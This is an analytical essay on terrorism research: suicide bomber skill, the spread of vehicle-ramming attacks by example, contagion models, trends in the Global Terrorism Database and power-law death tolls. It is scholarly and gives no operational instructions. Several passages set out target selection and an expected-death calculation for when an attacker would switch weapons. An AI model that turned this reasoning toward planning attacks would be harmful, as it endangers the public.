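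The materials were available long before the violence. Anarchists and Japanese kamikaze pilots used people to deliver bombs decades before Hezbollah did. But every group in Horowitz's sample had already killed someone, so his data can't show whether access to the tactic affects people without a cause to kill for.

### Skill among attackers who were all willing to die

Suicide bombers have all agreed to die in their attacks, so differences in how many people they kill are less likely to come from differences in motive. In *Human Capital and the Productivity of Suicide Bombers*, Benmelech and Berrebi (2007) used Israeli security records to study whether older and better-educated Palestinian suicide bombers killed more people. The records covered 148 bombers who carried out 135 attacks between September 2000 and August 2005. All but a few belonged to one of four organisations fighting the same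 enemy, and the attacks killed an average of 3.7 people each.

Organisations seemed to give the more important targets to more capable people. Each additional year of age raised the probability that a bomber would attack a city of more than 50,000 people by 4 percentage points, so a 25-year-old was 28 points more likely to do so than an 18-year-old. Bombers with education beyond high school were 14 points less likely to attack a military target. Bombers in the larger cities killed an average of 6.2 people, compared with 1.4 for the others.

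Age and education still predicted deaths after Benmelech and Berrebi accounted for the target, but only in large cities. They write that an educated bomber killed roughly four to six more people there than an uneducated one. This overstates their result, because those figures also include the educated bombers' worse results in smaller places. By their coefficients, educated bombers killed 2.34 fewer people than uneducated ones in smaller places and 1.65 more in large cities. Each extra year of age added about 0.3 deaths in a large city, so a 25-year-old would kill about two more people than an 18-year-old. The average attack killed fewer than four people, so these differences are meaningful.

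Younger and less educated bombers also failed more often. Of the 148 bombers, 42 failed or were caught by security forces or civilians. They were 18.8 years old on average, compared with 22.0 for the rest, and 7 percent had gone beyond high school, compared with 23 percent of the rest. Benmelech and Berrebi acknowledge that organisations may have given older recruits the missions with a lower risk of capture.

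Motive was only roughly constant, however. The failures included bombers who panicked or changed their minds, perhaps because they were less committed rather than less skilled. Benmelech and Berrebi also note that organisations may prefer educated recruits because education signals commitment. Part of the apparent effect of skill could therefore be due to motive.

Skill is also a poor explanation for the changes from year to year. In the sample, 30 suicide attacks killed 83 people in 2001, 55 killed 216 in 2002, and nine killed 11 in 2005. The education of young Palestinians cannot have changed enough in four years to produce such swings. Most of them must have another cause, such as changes in willingness to attack or in Israeli security measures.

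### Do attackers avoid new technology?

Many terrorism researchers doubt that new technology changes much, because they think terrorists are conservative about their methods. Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian make this case in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026), published by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Terrorist groups are short of resources and under constant pressure, and a failed operation can expose a network or deprive it of a safe haven, so these groups tend to prefer cheap methods they know will work.

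*Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* (Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin, 2026) also argues that terrorists have favoured cheap, accessible, reliable and adaptable technologies over sophisticated ones. It warns of "false affordance", where a tool seems to make something possible but does not. A would-be attacker may be drawn to a new method because it looks easy, and then fail with it.

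Peter Bergen, writing in CTC Sentinel (2026), gives an example of how deadly familiar weapons can be. Omar Mateen, who had no training from a terrorist group, shot and killed 49 people at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando in 2016. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five, although the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a leading biological weapons researcher, sent them. The comparison shows that expertise does not guarantee a high death toll. But it does not hold motive constant, because someone who posts letters to journalists and politicians may not be trying to kill as many people as someone who opens fire on a crowd.

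Cronin would accept much of this, because she already assumes that attackers avoid advanced technology until it becomes cheap and simple. Byman and Subrahmanian likewise call terrorists "often capable adopters", and Islamic State's use of drones supports their view. Once commercial drones were widely available, the group combined them with homemade ones and, according to Hammes, flew 70 missions against Iraqi forces within 24 hours in 2017. If attackers wait for a tool to become simple and reliable, then when that happens matters much more than when the tool was invented.

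Improvements to a new weapon may have no effect on deaths until it is reliable enough for attackers to switch to it. Suppose a familiar weapon works 80 percent of the time and kills ten people when it does, for an expected toll of eight. A new weapon would kill 100 but works only 1 percent of the time. An attacker who wants to kill as many people as possible will keep the familiar weapon until the new one works more than 8 percent of the time. An improvement from 1 to 7 percent therefore leaves the expected toll unchanged, while one from 8 to 16 percent doubles it. If the attacker fears failure and waits until the new weapon works 30 percent of the time, he switches later, but the expected toll then jumps from eight to 30.

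The calculation also assumes that the attacker wants more than ten deaths, which a group that fears losing its supporters may not.

The capability argument can become impossible to refute, because if attackers ignore a new tool, the argument's proponents can always say that the tool was not yet simple enough. Broekaret and Clarke criticise a related habit of assuming that any destructive tactic a new technology makes possible must transform terrorism. To test the argument fairly, researchers would have to say in advance how cheap, simple and reliable a tool must be, and then count the tools that met the standard but were never used to kill.

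## The case that known methods spread by example

For most of the car's history, hardly anyone drove one into a crowd on purpose. Such attacks multiplied after 2014, although access to cars had not changed. The attackers did not share a cause either. Some supported Islamic State, some hated Muslims, and many had no political aim.

If methods spread by example, attacks of one kind should come in bursts after a publicised success, without a change in access to the weapon or an earlier change in ideology. The method should also pass between people who otherwise disagree. A new wish to kill should instead increase attacks by the people who hold it, whatever weapon they use, and new access should increase attacks once the weapon becomes available.

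### Vehicle ramming since 1964

*Smashing Into Crowds* (Jenkins and Butterworth, 2019) lists 184 vehicle attacks on the public up to September 2019, excluding those in war zones, police chases and quarrels between motorists. The earliest was in 1964, when an angry bus driver in Taipei ran down four people, killing three. In 1973 a young woman killed eight people at a tram stop in Prague. Terrorists first adopted the method in the 1990s, when Palestinian attackers began using it in Israel.

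The record contains 59 attacks up to the end of 2013 and 125 in the following five and three-quarter years. The table gives the yearly figures and includes three of the attacker groups that Jenkins and Butterworth distinguish. Their "mentally disturbed" category relies largely on press reports.

| Year | Attacks | Deaths | Jihadist attacks | Attacks by mentally disturbed people | Palestinian attacks |
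|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 11 | 62 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 2015 | 19 | 13 | 1 | 6 | 12 |
| 2016 | 11 | 102 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 2017 | 36 | 63 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| 2018 | 35 | 61 | 3 | 19 | 5 |
| 2019 (to September) | 13 | 19 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

Part of the long-term rise must come from better records, because old attacks that hurt few people are hard to find. When Jenkins and Butterworth searched more thoroughly for their 2019 edition, their count for China rose from three attacks to 28. Neighbouring years are safer to compare. Excluding the Palestinian attacks, there were 7 attacks in 2014, 7 in 2015, 8 in 2016, 29 in 2017 and 30 in 2018. Deaths are harder to overlook, and they also rose. Excluding the 2016 attack in Nice, which killed 86 people, ramming attacks killed 16 people in 2016 and 63 in 2017. The deadliest attack of 2017, in Barcelona, killed 13, so no single event explains that year's total.

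The Palestinian ramming attacks peaked earlier, in 2015. *‘I did my bit’* (Miller and Hayward, 2019) describes them as part of a wider wave of violence that also included individuals attacking Israelis with knives and other sharp tools. Commentators blamed poverty, stalled peace talks and disputes over the Temple Mount in Jerusalem. A rise in several methods at once suggests that more people wanted to attack, so this first wave is weak evidence that ramming in particular spread by example. The later rise in Europe and North America fits that explanation better.

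### Propaganda and the attack in Nice

Jihadist groups had been recommending vehicle ramming for years. Al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen did so in its online magazine in 2010, but 55 months passed before the first attack that Jenkins and Butterworth could clearly label jihadist. Al-Adnani's appeal of September 2014 mentioned cars among several ways to kill. A few weeks later, a supporter used his car to kill a Canadian soldier. According to Alexandre Rodde and Justin Olmstead in CTC Sentinel (2025), the West then had no terrorist ramming until January 2016.

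On 14 July 2016 an Islamic State sympathiser drove a lorry through a holiday crowd in Nice, and in December another attacker killed 12 people at a Berlin Christmas market. Islamic State didn't publish its article on ramming until November, so its propagandists may have been copying the Nice attack too. Rodde and Olmstead list 18 terrorist rammings in the West between January 2014 and March 2025, which killed 152 people. Eight took place in 2017. Rodde and Olmstead conclude that a deadly, widely reported attack is a better warning of further attacks than a leader's call for them.

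The order of events supports them, but 18 attacks is a small sample, and Islamic State's strength also changed over the same years. Rodde and Olmstead attribute the decline after 2017 to the group's weakening, an explanation based on motive. The immediate response to the Nice attack was also small. Counter Extremism Project's *Vehicles as Weapons of Terror* (2026) says the Nice attack set off a wave that autumn that killed 12 people and wounded 67. Those totals match the casualties of two attacks, in Berlin and at a university in Ohio, and all the deaths were in Berlin.

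Attackers whom Jenkins and Butterworth class as mentally disturbed carried out three attacks in 2016, ten in 2017 and 19 in 2018, while jihadist attacks fell from ten to three in 2018. Islamic State's strength cannot easily explain a rise in attacks by people who did not support it, but two years of heavily reported rammings could.

A competing explanation is that attackers turned to cars because other weapons had become harder to get. Miller and Hayward doubt this, since counter-terrorist security had been in place for decades. Jenkins and Butterworth take it more seriously, pointing out that explosives became harder to obtain, Israel's West Bank barrier obstructed smuggling, and police surveillance made it riskier to conspire with others. Such substitution may well have contributed to the attacks in Israel. It explains attacks in the United States less well, because guns are easy to buy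 there. Jenkins and Butterworth still count 39 rammings in the country, most of them by people who had probably never considered making a bomb.

### The attacks of 2024 and 2025

Terrorist ramming in the West became rare after 2017, but other drivers continued to attack crowds. Jenkins and Butterworth (2025), in *Update on Vehicle Rammings*, count 27 attacks and 76 deaths worldwide between November 2024 and July 2025. One man in Guangdong, China, angry about his divorce settlement, caused more than half of those deaths when he drove into people exercising at a stadium. In December a Saudi psychiatrist who opposed Islam drove through the Christmas market in Magdeburg, Germany, killing six. Less than two weeks later, on 1 January 2025, a US Army veteran with an Islamic State flag on his truck killed 14 people in New Orleans, the deadliest ramming on record in the United States. Attacks in Munich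 and Mannheim killed two people each, and in April a man with a history of mental illness killed 11 at a street festival in Vancouver.

Only eight of the 27 attacks were ideological. The 27 attacks amount to an annual rate of 36, the same as in 2017, so the surge was a return to the earlier peak. In September 2026, Peter Bergen's short list of American cases in CTC Sentinel still ended with the New Orleans attack.

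### Telling contagion from a common cause

Attacks can cluster by chance, even if no attacker copies another. According to Jenkins and Butterworth, 26 of the 35 rammings in 2018 fell into five runs, each lasting between 17 and 28 days. If 35 attacks are scattered at random over a year, a given 20-day period will contain about two on average, and five or more about one time in twenty, so someone who searches the whole year for a period with five or more will probably find one. Five runs are harder to attribute to chance, but their differing lengths suggest that Jenkins and Butterworth set the boundaries after seeing the dates.

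Models of contagion make the comparison with chance explicit. The usual form is a self-exciting process, in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events:

expected attacks on day t = μ(t) + Σ δ × g(t − s)

The background rate μ(t) covers attacks that would happen anyway. The sum runs over all earlier attacks, where s is the day of each attack. On average, each attack directly sets off δ more, and g spreads them over the following days. Suppose the background rate is two attacks a month and δ is 0.5. Each background attack leads to an average of half an attack, which leads to a quarter of an attack, and so on, for a total of two including the original. The long-run rate is then four a month, half of them imitations. If δ is 0.9, the long-run rate is 20 a month, and if δ reaches 1, the rate keeps rising instead of levelling off.

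A common cause instead raises the background rate of attacks. A war or a massacre abroad may anger many people at once, and several of them may attack within the same two weeks without having heard of each other. Suppressing news of the first attack would not prevent the others, whereas it would help if the attacks were spreading by contagion.

*Modelling the Proliferation of Terrorism Via Diffusion and Contagion* (White, Ruggeri and Porter, 2016) fitted a model of this kind to daily attack counts from the GTD for Afghanistan, Iraq and Israel between 2000 and 2016. The paper uses "diffusion" to mean the response to outside events, not the spread of a capability. In Afghanistan, the background rate of attacks attributed to such events rose as the Taliban regrouped after the American invasion, and it climbed sharply from 2011, when Osama bin Laden died and the United States announced troop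 withdrawals. Each attack also set off, on average, fewer than one further attack. The expected delay was 1.6 days, and the chance of a delay longer than three days was under 5 percent.

That is very quick for a stranger to hear of an attack, decide to copy it and act. In a country with an organised insurgency, the short delay more likely reflects groups carrying out several operations close together, and White and colleagues interpret the size of the effect as a measure of operational capability. They also let the background rate change only smoothly, so a brief outside shock could look like contagion. The effect was about the same at most death tolls, though it may have been larger above 50 deaths, where the data are thin. If publicised successes drive imitation, one would expect deadlier attacks to have a more clearly larger effect.

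The model combines all kinds of attack, so it cannot show whether any particular method spread. A better test for ramming would be whether rammings, but not stabbings or shootings, become more common after a widely reported ramming, since a shared grievance should increase all three.

Parker (2024), in *Terrorism in the Age of Indecency*, argues that social media is a common cause of the similar tactics adopted by far-right attackers in North America and jihadists in Europe, because both now tend to radicalise online, act alone and seek recognition from online peers. He prefers the word "convergence" to "contagion", since there is often no proof of whom a lone attacker copied if he died or left few digital traces. But social media also carries examples of earlier attacks, so it could be both a common cause and a channel for imitation.

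### Hijacked aircraft and poisoned capsules

The attacks of 11 September 2001 also reused old technology. Airliners had been flying for decades, and hijacking was a familiar crime. Jenkins and Butterworth count 303 hijackings between 1968 and 1972, with the annual number rising from 28 in 1968 to 84 in 1969. In November 1972, the three men who had hijacked Southern Airways Flight 49 threatened to crash it into a nuclear facility at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Jenkins and Butterworth see this threat as the beginning of the idea that al-Qaeda carried out 29 years later.

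The idea was old, but the method was arguably not within everyone's reach. Al-Qaeda had to find men willing to die, train some of them as pilots and coordinate four teams. It was also not copying a recent success. The September 11 attacks show that a deadly use of familiar technology can go untried for decades, but that is only part of the case for spread by example.

The September 11 attacks also produced no wave of copies, despite enormous publicity. Airlines strengthened cockpit doors, and passengers stopped assuming that a hijacker wanted to land. Those on the fourth aircraft fought back that morning, after learning by telephone what had happened to the others. Potential victims, as well as attackers, can learn from an example. Seeing what happened to earlier attackers can also discourage imitation. None of the 225 people who hijacked aircraft in 1968 and 1969 died in the attempt, but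 21 of the 120 hijackers in 1972 were killed. Hijackings fell steeply after that year, as universal passenger screening began in the United States.

The Tylenol murders had clearer imitators. In 1982 seven people in the Chicago area died after taking Tylenol painkiller capsules that someone had poisoned, and the police never solved the case. The US Food and Drug Administration received about 270 reports of suspected tampering in roughly the next month, but considered only a few dozen of them genuine. Many of the rest came from frightened customers checking what they bought, so the total overstates how many people copied the crime. Real cases continued for years, however. In 1986 Stella Nickell, a woman in Washington State, fatally poisoned her husband for insurance money. She left other contaminated painkillers in shops to make his death look random, and a stranger bought one and died. Shops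 had sold loose capsules in easily opened packages long before 1982, and people had long killed for insurance money, but the Tylenol case added a method and a cover story.

### What an example gives the next attacker

An example can supply the idea of a method, evidence that it works, or a reason to attack. The idea alone is often not enough. In 2001, during the second Palestinian uprising, a Palestinian bus driver rammed a crowded stop in Israel and killed eight people, and Hamas claimed responsibility. People had the motive, the vehicles and a recent success to copy, but Jenkins and Butterworth record no other ramming during the uprising, which saw hundreds of bombings and shootings. The groups could still get explosives, which may be why so few people needed another method.

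The Nice attack probably taught people who had thought of ramming as a way to kill one or two people that it could kill dozens. This knowledge did not give anyone new skills, but it may have made ramming more attractive to a person who was already willing to kill.

In other cases the earlier attack also supplied the motive. Darren Osborne drove a van into worshippers near a mosque in Finsbury Park, London, in June 2017, killing one man. He said it was revenge for the attack on London Bridge, in which Islamic State supporters had used a van and knives. His sister said he had taken no interest in politics. The University of Kent's *Rise in vehicle attacks a 'social virus' spread by media networks* reports that the two attacks were only 16 days apart, and that two similar attacks on Muslims followed within six days. Alek Minassian, who killed ten people with a van in Toronto in 2018, admired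 a man who had killed six in California four years earlier, mostly by stabbing and shooting. Minassian shared that man's resentment of women and hoped to inspire others, a pattern better known among mass shooters.

By 2025 almost everyone in Germany must have known that a car could be used to kill people in a crowd. If the Magdeburg attack did prompt the ones in Munich and Mannheim, it must have done so other than by supplying the idea, perhaps by reminding the attackers of the method or making an attack seem more worthwhile. Publicity about biological weapons might have a similar effect, but few of the people it reached could act on it as easily as a driver can.

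Israeli officials who traced attackers' internet activity found that many had been thinking about ramming well before they did it. A recent example may therefore affect when people attack more than whether they do. Suppose ten people are each going to kill one person with a knife. If an example makes them use cars instead and kill three people each, it adds 20 deaths without creating any new attackers. If it leaves those ten unchanged but persuades five others to attack, killing three people each, it adds 15 deaths. If it only brings the ten attacks forward by a month, it produces a burst in the data but no additional deaths.

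## Whether attacks have become deadlier since 1970

The yearly number of terrorist attacks worldwide in the Global Terrorism Database (GTD) climbed gradually from 1970 until the early 1990s, declined until the mid-2000s and then rose steeply to a peak in 2014. By 2020, the last year plotted in Gleditsch, Polo and Ruggeri's *A transformation of political violence?* (2026), the count had fallen but was still high by historical standards. Deaths followed a similar course after the mid-2000s.

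A comparison between two years therefore depends heavily on the years chosen. Gleditsch and colleagues recall that in 2015 a widely reported edition of the Global Terrorism Index gave a fivefold increase in attacks since 11 September 2001. In its security review that year, the British government took the growth of terrorism as a core premise when it promised to train more staff. But 2001 falls in the trough between the two waves, and a comparison with the early 1990s gives a smaller increase. The upturn began a few years after the September 11 attacks, when large-scale resistance to the American-led campaigns in Afghanistan and Iraq emerged.

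LaFree and Dugan attribute much of the 2014 peak to the rapid rise of Islamic State, which carried out five of the 20 deadliest attacks between 1970 and 2014. Figures for later years come from a different database, TerrorismTracker, which the risk-intelligence company Dragonfly has compiled from open sources since January 2007. The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2026* (2026), which uses this database, reports that deaths peaked at 10,882 in 2015 and had fallen by almost half by 2025, to the lowest total in the series.

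The two databases do not form one continuous record. The GTD lists well over 10,000 attacks in its peak year, while TerrorismTracker lists 2,944 for 2025. Some of that gap is a real decline, but some may come from different rules about what to include, so joining the two series could exaggerate the fall.

### Deaths per attack and the mix of attacks

Worldwide, deaths per attack have both risen and fallen in recent years. Vision of Humanity's *What is the Global Terrorism Index?*, a summary of earlier editions, lists rising lethality among the findings for 2023. In 2025 the ratio fell to about 1.9, but it differed greatly between countries, as these figures for that year from the Institute for Economics & Peace show. The ratios are calculated from the totals, except in Burkina Faso, where the institute gives the ratio and the number of attacks is calculated from it.

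| Country | Deaths | Attacks | Deaths per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burkina Faso | 846 | about 59 | 14.3 |
| Niger | 703 | 88 | 8.0 |
| Nigeria | 750 | 171 | 4.4 |
| Somalia | 317 | 90 | 3.5 |
| Mali | 341 | 106 | 3.2 |
| United States | 28 | 13 | 2.2 |
| Pakistan | 1,139 | 1,045 | 1.1 |
| Syria | 156 | 243 | 0.6 |
| World | 5,582 | 2,944 | 1.9 |

Pakistan alone had more than a third of the world's attacks. Without it, the worldwide ratio would be 2.3.

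According to the Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index Briefing 2026* (2026), the Sahel, the belt of countries along the southern edge of the Sahara, accounted for under 1 percent of terrorism deaths in 2007 and more than half in 2025. Over the same period, deaths fell by 99 percent in Iraq and 95 percent in Afghanistan. A geographic shift this large can change the worldwide ratio even if the groups in each region kill at the same rate as before.

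Burkina Faso shows the same problem within one country. In 2023 its deaths rose by 68 percent while attacks fell by 17 percent, so deaths per attack doubled. In 2025 the ratio rose again, to 14.3. Yet attacks by the country's main jihadist group, Jamaat Nusrat al-Islam wal Muslimeen (JNIM), became less deadly. They killed 979 people in 49 attacks in 2024, about 20 per attack, and 755 in 48 attacks in 2025, about 16 per attack. The national ratio could still rise because attacks by other groups and unidentified attackers, which killed fewer people each, almost disappeared. The institute's figures imply at least 58 such attacks in 2024 and only about 11 in 2025.

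Security measures can also change the mix of attack types. Gleditsch and colleagues cite work by the economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler, who found that airport metal detectors reduced hijackings in the 1970s but led to more attacks of other kinds. A hijacking that ended in negotiation killed nobody, so if some of the attacks that replaced hijackings did kill, deaths per attack would have risen even if terrorists wanted no more deaths than before.

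### Breaks in the records

The GTD has no data for 1993, just after the first peak, so it cannot show exactly when the decline began. A chart that treated the missing year as zero would show a false collapse.

A change in which attacks a database covers can mislead researchers more than a missing year, because it is harder to notice. The Terrorism Knowledge Base, which the Memorial Institute for the Prevention of Terrorism (MIPT) ran until 2008, drew on RAND's records and so began to cover domestic attacks fully only in 1998. Suppose that two years each have 400 international attacks, averaging one death each, and 1,600 domestic attacks, averaging two. If researchers count only the international attacks in the first year and all attacks in the second, deaths per attack appear to rise from 1 to 1.8.

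News coverage has also improved, so the databases now include attacks that would once have gone unnoticed. This could explain a rise in the number of attacks. If it does, most of the additional attacks should be minor ones, because journalists were always likely to report a massacre, and the share of attacks that killed nobody should rise. Gleditsch and colleagues found that this share fell in the GTD during the years when attacks were increasing. They conclude that better reporting cannot explain the increase by itself.

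Their check also gives the clearest sign in the GTD that attacks became deadlier in the sense that a larger proportion of them killed someone, but it is not conclusive. Much of the increase took place in war zones, where a bomb that hurts nobody may not make the news, and a database that misses such bombs will overstate the proportion of attacks that kill.

### How much of the rise took place in civil wars

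To find out whether terrorism was replacing war or accompanying it, Gleditsch and colleagues compared the GTD with the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a Swedish record of armed conflicts. They counted a country as in civil war in any year when fighting between the government and a non-state group killed at least 25 people. Countries in civil war have accounted for more than half of terrorist attacks fairly consistently since the 1980s. Their share rose above 80 percent after the invasion of Iraq in 2003 and stayed there, even as the total number of attacks later fell. In countries without a civil war, attacks rose until the early 1990s but did not rise notably after the mid-2000s.

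Most of the recent increase therefore happened in countries at war, though the attacks were not necessarily part of those wars. The comparison classifies attacks by country, so an attack in a country's capital counts as wartime terrorism even if the fighting is in a distant province and the attacker has no connection to it. The threshold of 25 battle deaths also counts some small conflicts as wars.

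Gleditsch and colleagues found little support for the idea that researchers began to label ordinary fighting as terrorism after 2001. When they kept only attacks that met the GTD's stricter criteria, there were fewer attacks overall, but the shares inside and outside civil wars did not change. They also matched attacks to particular rebel groups, using data up to 2011, and measured how much of each group's recorded violence was terrorism. The average share rose after 2003, but it had also been high around 1990, whereas a steadily looser definition would have produced a steady rise.

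Some researchers think terrorism has increasingly become one of the methods rebels use to fight a war. The Tamil Tigers, for example, fought a conventional campaign in northern Sri Lanka while sending suicide bombers to the capital, which forced the government to divert troops from the front. Attacks were much more common during civil wars than before or after them, although they rose slightly in the year before a war began. Terrorism also declined when wars ended, so it did not replace the fighting.

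The rebels were also weaker on average. The average ratio of rebel to government troops fell from above 0.20 before about 2001 to below 0.1 afterwards. Weaker rebels tend to rely more on terrorism because they can't win many battles. Gleditsch and colleagues estimate that the decline in relative strength would have added about 300 attacks between 2000 and 2011. That is about 25 a year, when the yearly total runs into the thousands, and they acknowledge that this small effect can't account for the whole increase. Still, a rise in attacks is poor evidence that capability has spread, because some groups may use terrorism more when they lack the means to do anything else.

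### Soldiers, villagers and the West

Terrorism is even harder to separate from war in the figures from the Institute for Economics & Peace. In Burkina Faso, police and soldiers made up 643 of the 846 people killed in 2025. The deadliest attack in the world that year was a JNIM assault on a Burkinabé military position, which killed 120 soldiers and supplied the attackers with ammunition and vehicles. Ten of the year's 20 deadliest attacks struck soldiers or military positions. Gleditsch and colleagues define terrorism as violence whose immediate victims are not its main target but a means of putting pressure on a government. A raid to destroy an army post hardly fits that definition.

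All 20 attacks took place in sub-Saharan Africa, and most of the weapons were familiar. In three cases, all in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the attackers beheaded their victims or killed them with machetes and other blades, and the tolls were 70, 45 and 43. The attackers had enough armed men, and nobody was protecting the victims. Their capability came from organisation and had little to do with new technology.

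JNIM's recent record also suggests that greater capability does not always mean more civilian deaths. In Burkina Faso, attacks on police and soldiers killed an average of about 10 people each in 2024 and 19 in 2025, while civilian deaths fell from 996 to 157. The institute attributes this fall to jihadists in the region wanting to win support and consolidate the territory they have gained. If the institute is right, this is the restraint that Klein's account of audiences predicts. But the group has also turned to blockading towns and attacking supply routes, which can harm civilians without appearing in a count of attacks. Killings may also go unreported where the government has lost control, and outside assessments suggest that the army holds at most 30 percent of the country.

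Only 1 percent of the world's deaths from terrorism in 2025 occurred outside countries affected by conflict. Terrorists killed 57 people in the West that year, 280 percent more than in 2024, which implies 15 deaths in 2024. The attacks in New Orleans and at Bondi Beach in Sydney, where two jihadists killed 15 people at the end of the year, account for 29 of the 57. Without those two attacks, deaths would have risen from 15 to 28. When totals are this small, one or two attackers can determine whether a region appears to have a trend.

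### Why one attack can look like a trend

The same thing happens in much larger samples, because of how death tolls are distributed. In the 1940s Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and meteorologist, showed that wars become rarer in a regular way as they become deadlier. Clauset and Gleditsch (2012), in *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations*, report that terrorist attacks follow the same pattern, known as a power law:

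Pr(x) ∝ x^(−α)

The probability that an attack kills at least x people is proportional to x^(−(α−1)), where a larger α means that attacks become rarer more quickly as x increases.

Suppose α is 2.4 and the pattern begins at ten deaths. Attacks that kill at least 100 people are then about 25 times rarer than attacks that kill at least ten, because 10^1.4 is about 25. Attacks that kill at least 1,000 are about 630 times rarer. A bell curve would make attacks this large far rarer still. Half of the attacks kill 16 people or fewer, but the average attack kills 35, and the deadliest 1 percent cause about 27 percent of all deaths.

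A power law has infinite variance when α is 3 or less. The variance of a real sample is always finite, but it tends to keep growing as researchers add more attacks. The usual margins of error depend on the variance, so they are unreliable here. The average settles on a stable value if α is above 2, but very slowly, and a single attack can change it a lot.

A single attack can change whether worldwide deaths per attack rise or fall in a given year. The deadliest attack of 2025 killed 120 people, whereas the deadliest of 2023 killed more than 1,100. If one more attack on the scale of the 2023 one had taken place in 2025, deaths per attack would have risen from 2.1 to about 2.3 instead of falling. Terrorism would have appeared to be getting deadlier, even though the other 2,944 attacks were unchanged.

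When there are more attacks, the deadliest is also likely to be worse, even if the distribution of deaths per attack stays the same, just as the highest of 100 dice throws is likely to beat the highest of two. With α at 2.4, ten times as many attacks would typically make the largest about five times deadlier. Islamic State carried out five of the 20 deadliest attacks, which may partly reflect how active the group was at a time when attacks were more frequent than ever.

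If deaths per attack follow a power law, the September 11 attacks are much weaker evidence than they appear to be that terrorism had entered a new and deadlier period. Suppose there are 1,000 attacks that each kill at least ten people, and α is again 2.4. The chance that at least one of them kills at least 3,000 is about 29 percent, so an attack of that size would not require any change in the underlying pattern. The estimate is very sensitive to α. If α is 2.6, the chance is about 10 percent, and if it is 2.2, the chance is about two thirds. The calculation also assumes that the most extreme attacks follow the same pattern as ordinary ones, which may be wrong for an operation that needed trained pilots and years of planning.

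Clauset and Gleditsch report that the power-law pattern persisted for 40 years, through the spread of suicide bombing and the disappearance of many terrorist groups, and that it held for explosives, firearms, arson and knives. A steady rise in deadliness should have changed the pattern, so its persistence is evidence against a large and lasting increase in the deadliness of fatal attacks, though it doesn't rule out a smaller one. Death tolls can follow a power law in every decade while α changes slightly, and even a slight change affects how common the deadliest attacks are. In the example above, a fall in α from 2.4 to 2.2 would make attacks with at least 1,000 deaths two and a half times as common among attacks that kill ten or more.

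### Experienced groups attack more often

Clauset and Gleditsch also examined whether groups become deadlier as they grow. They took 910 organisations from the MIPT database, covering 1968 to early 2008, and put each group's attacks in chronological order. They could then compare every group's first attack, every group's second attack, and so on, regardless of the year. They also had experts' rough estimates of membership for nearly 400 of the groups.

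Groups attacked more frequently as they gained experience. The median gap between a group's first and second attacks was 124 days. It fell to 35 days after the 12th attack and 21 days after the 25th. On average, the gap shrank in proportion to the number of attacks a group had carried out. Only 23 percent of groups carried out more than ten attacks.

Clauset and Gleditsch attribute the acceleration to recruitment. If a small cell needs 100 days to prepare an attack, a group with one cell attacks every 100 days. If its attacks attract enough recruits for four cells working at the same time, the group attacks every 25 days on average, although no cell works any faster. The new attacks bring in more recruits, and the process repeats. Among the 80 groups with a size estimate and at least two recorded deadly attacks, larger groups had shorter gaps between attacks.

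Deaths per deadly attack, however, did not increase with a group's experience. A group's first deadly attack killed an average of 6.7 people, while deadly attacks by groups that had already carried out more than 100 attacks killed an average of 5.1. The correlation between experience and deaths was close to zero. This result is more convincing because the method should have made experienced groups look deadlier. Clauset and Gleditsch counted a group's attacks on the same day as one event and added the deaths together, and very active groups were the most likely to carry out several attacks in a day.

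They conclude that an attack by a small group is as likely to be very deadly as an attack by a large one. But a group that attacks 100 times is much more likely to produce an extreme result at some point than one that attacks once, because it has 100 chances.

The result seems to conflict with the finding by Asal and Rethemeyer that larger and religious groups are more lethal. It conflicts less once the group's total is broken down:

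total deaths = number of attacks × share of attacks that kill × deaths per deadly attack

Asal and Rethemeyer studied the total number of people each organisation killed. Clauset and Gleditsch found that an organisation's size and experience affect how many attacks it carries out, but not how many people it kills per attack. A group can therefore have a higher total without its individual attacks being deadlier. If two groups kill an average of five people per attack, and one carries out ten attacks while the other carries out 40, their totals are 50 and 200.

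Ideology could raise the total in the same way. Among the most active groups, religious groups accelerated fastest, and deaths per deadly attack differed little between ideologies. But the comparison included only 17 religious groups, and the estimate of their acceleration is so imprecise that the difference from secular groups could be due to chance. Ideology may also affect the share of attacks that are deadly. Carson and Suppenbach found that attacks linked to the global jihadist movement were much more likely to kill someone, which would raise deaths per attack even if the deadly attacks killed no more people than those of other groups.

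Talibova and Wayne, however, found that larger groups caused more casualties per attack. Their measure includes the wounded, and they compared averages, which a few enormous attacks can pull up. Clauset and Gleditsch used logarithms for most of their analysis, which reduces the influence of those attacks. This makes their result more stable but less informative about the extreme attacks that cause so many of the deaths.

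### The increase that needs an explanation

The number of attacks and deaths rose sharply between the mid-2000s and 2014 or 2015, mostly in countries at civil war, while the share of attacks that killed nobody fell. Deaths have since fallen substantially, so the evidence does not show a steady rise in deadliness since 1970. Hoffman and Laqueur wrote about a deadlier kind of terrorism in the 1990s, when attacks in the GTD were becoming less frequent, so they were trying to explain a different increase.

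The concentration in war zones is hard to explain by the spread of either skills or ideas alone. Bomb-making instructions, mobile phones and online propaganda also reached peaceful countries, so if either were enough, attacks should have risen there too. One possible explanation is that the wish to attack did spread, but the police stopped more of the attackers. The Institute for Economics & Peace reports that between 2022 and 2025, security services in the West foiled 68 percent of terrorist plots involving only adults and 97 percent of those involving a minor. Counts of completed attacks exclude these foiled plots. Where the state controls only part of its territory, a similar group could recruit, train and prepare with much less interference, so the same motives would lead to more deaths.

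Extremely deadly attacks in peaceful countries are too rare to show reliably whether their rate has changed. If such an attack happens once every 20 years on average, a 50-year record would contain two or three on average. Even if the true rate doubled halfway through, there would be a fair chance that the second half had no more attacks than the first.

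## How motive can be separated from means

A rise in deaths per attack does not by itself show whether attackers wanted more deaths or had better weapons, because what people want affects which weapons they get. Someone who hopes to kill 50 strangers has more reason to buy a powerful rifle than someone who wants to kill one particular colleague. If attacks with rifles cause more deaths than attacks with pistols, part of the difference comes from the rifle and part from the aims of the person who chose it.

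Motive and means are easier to separate in public mass shootings in the United States than in war-zone terrorism. Nearly all the attackers act alone, so allies, territory and group size matter little. Investigators can usually establish which guns an attacker used, and sometimes what the attacker hoped to achieve.

### Dividing a rise in deaths by weapon

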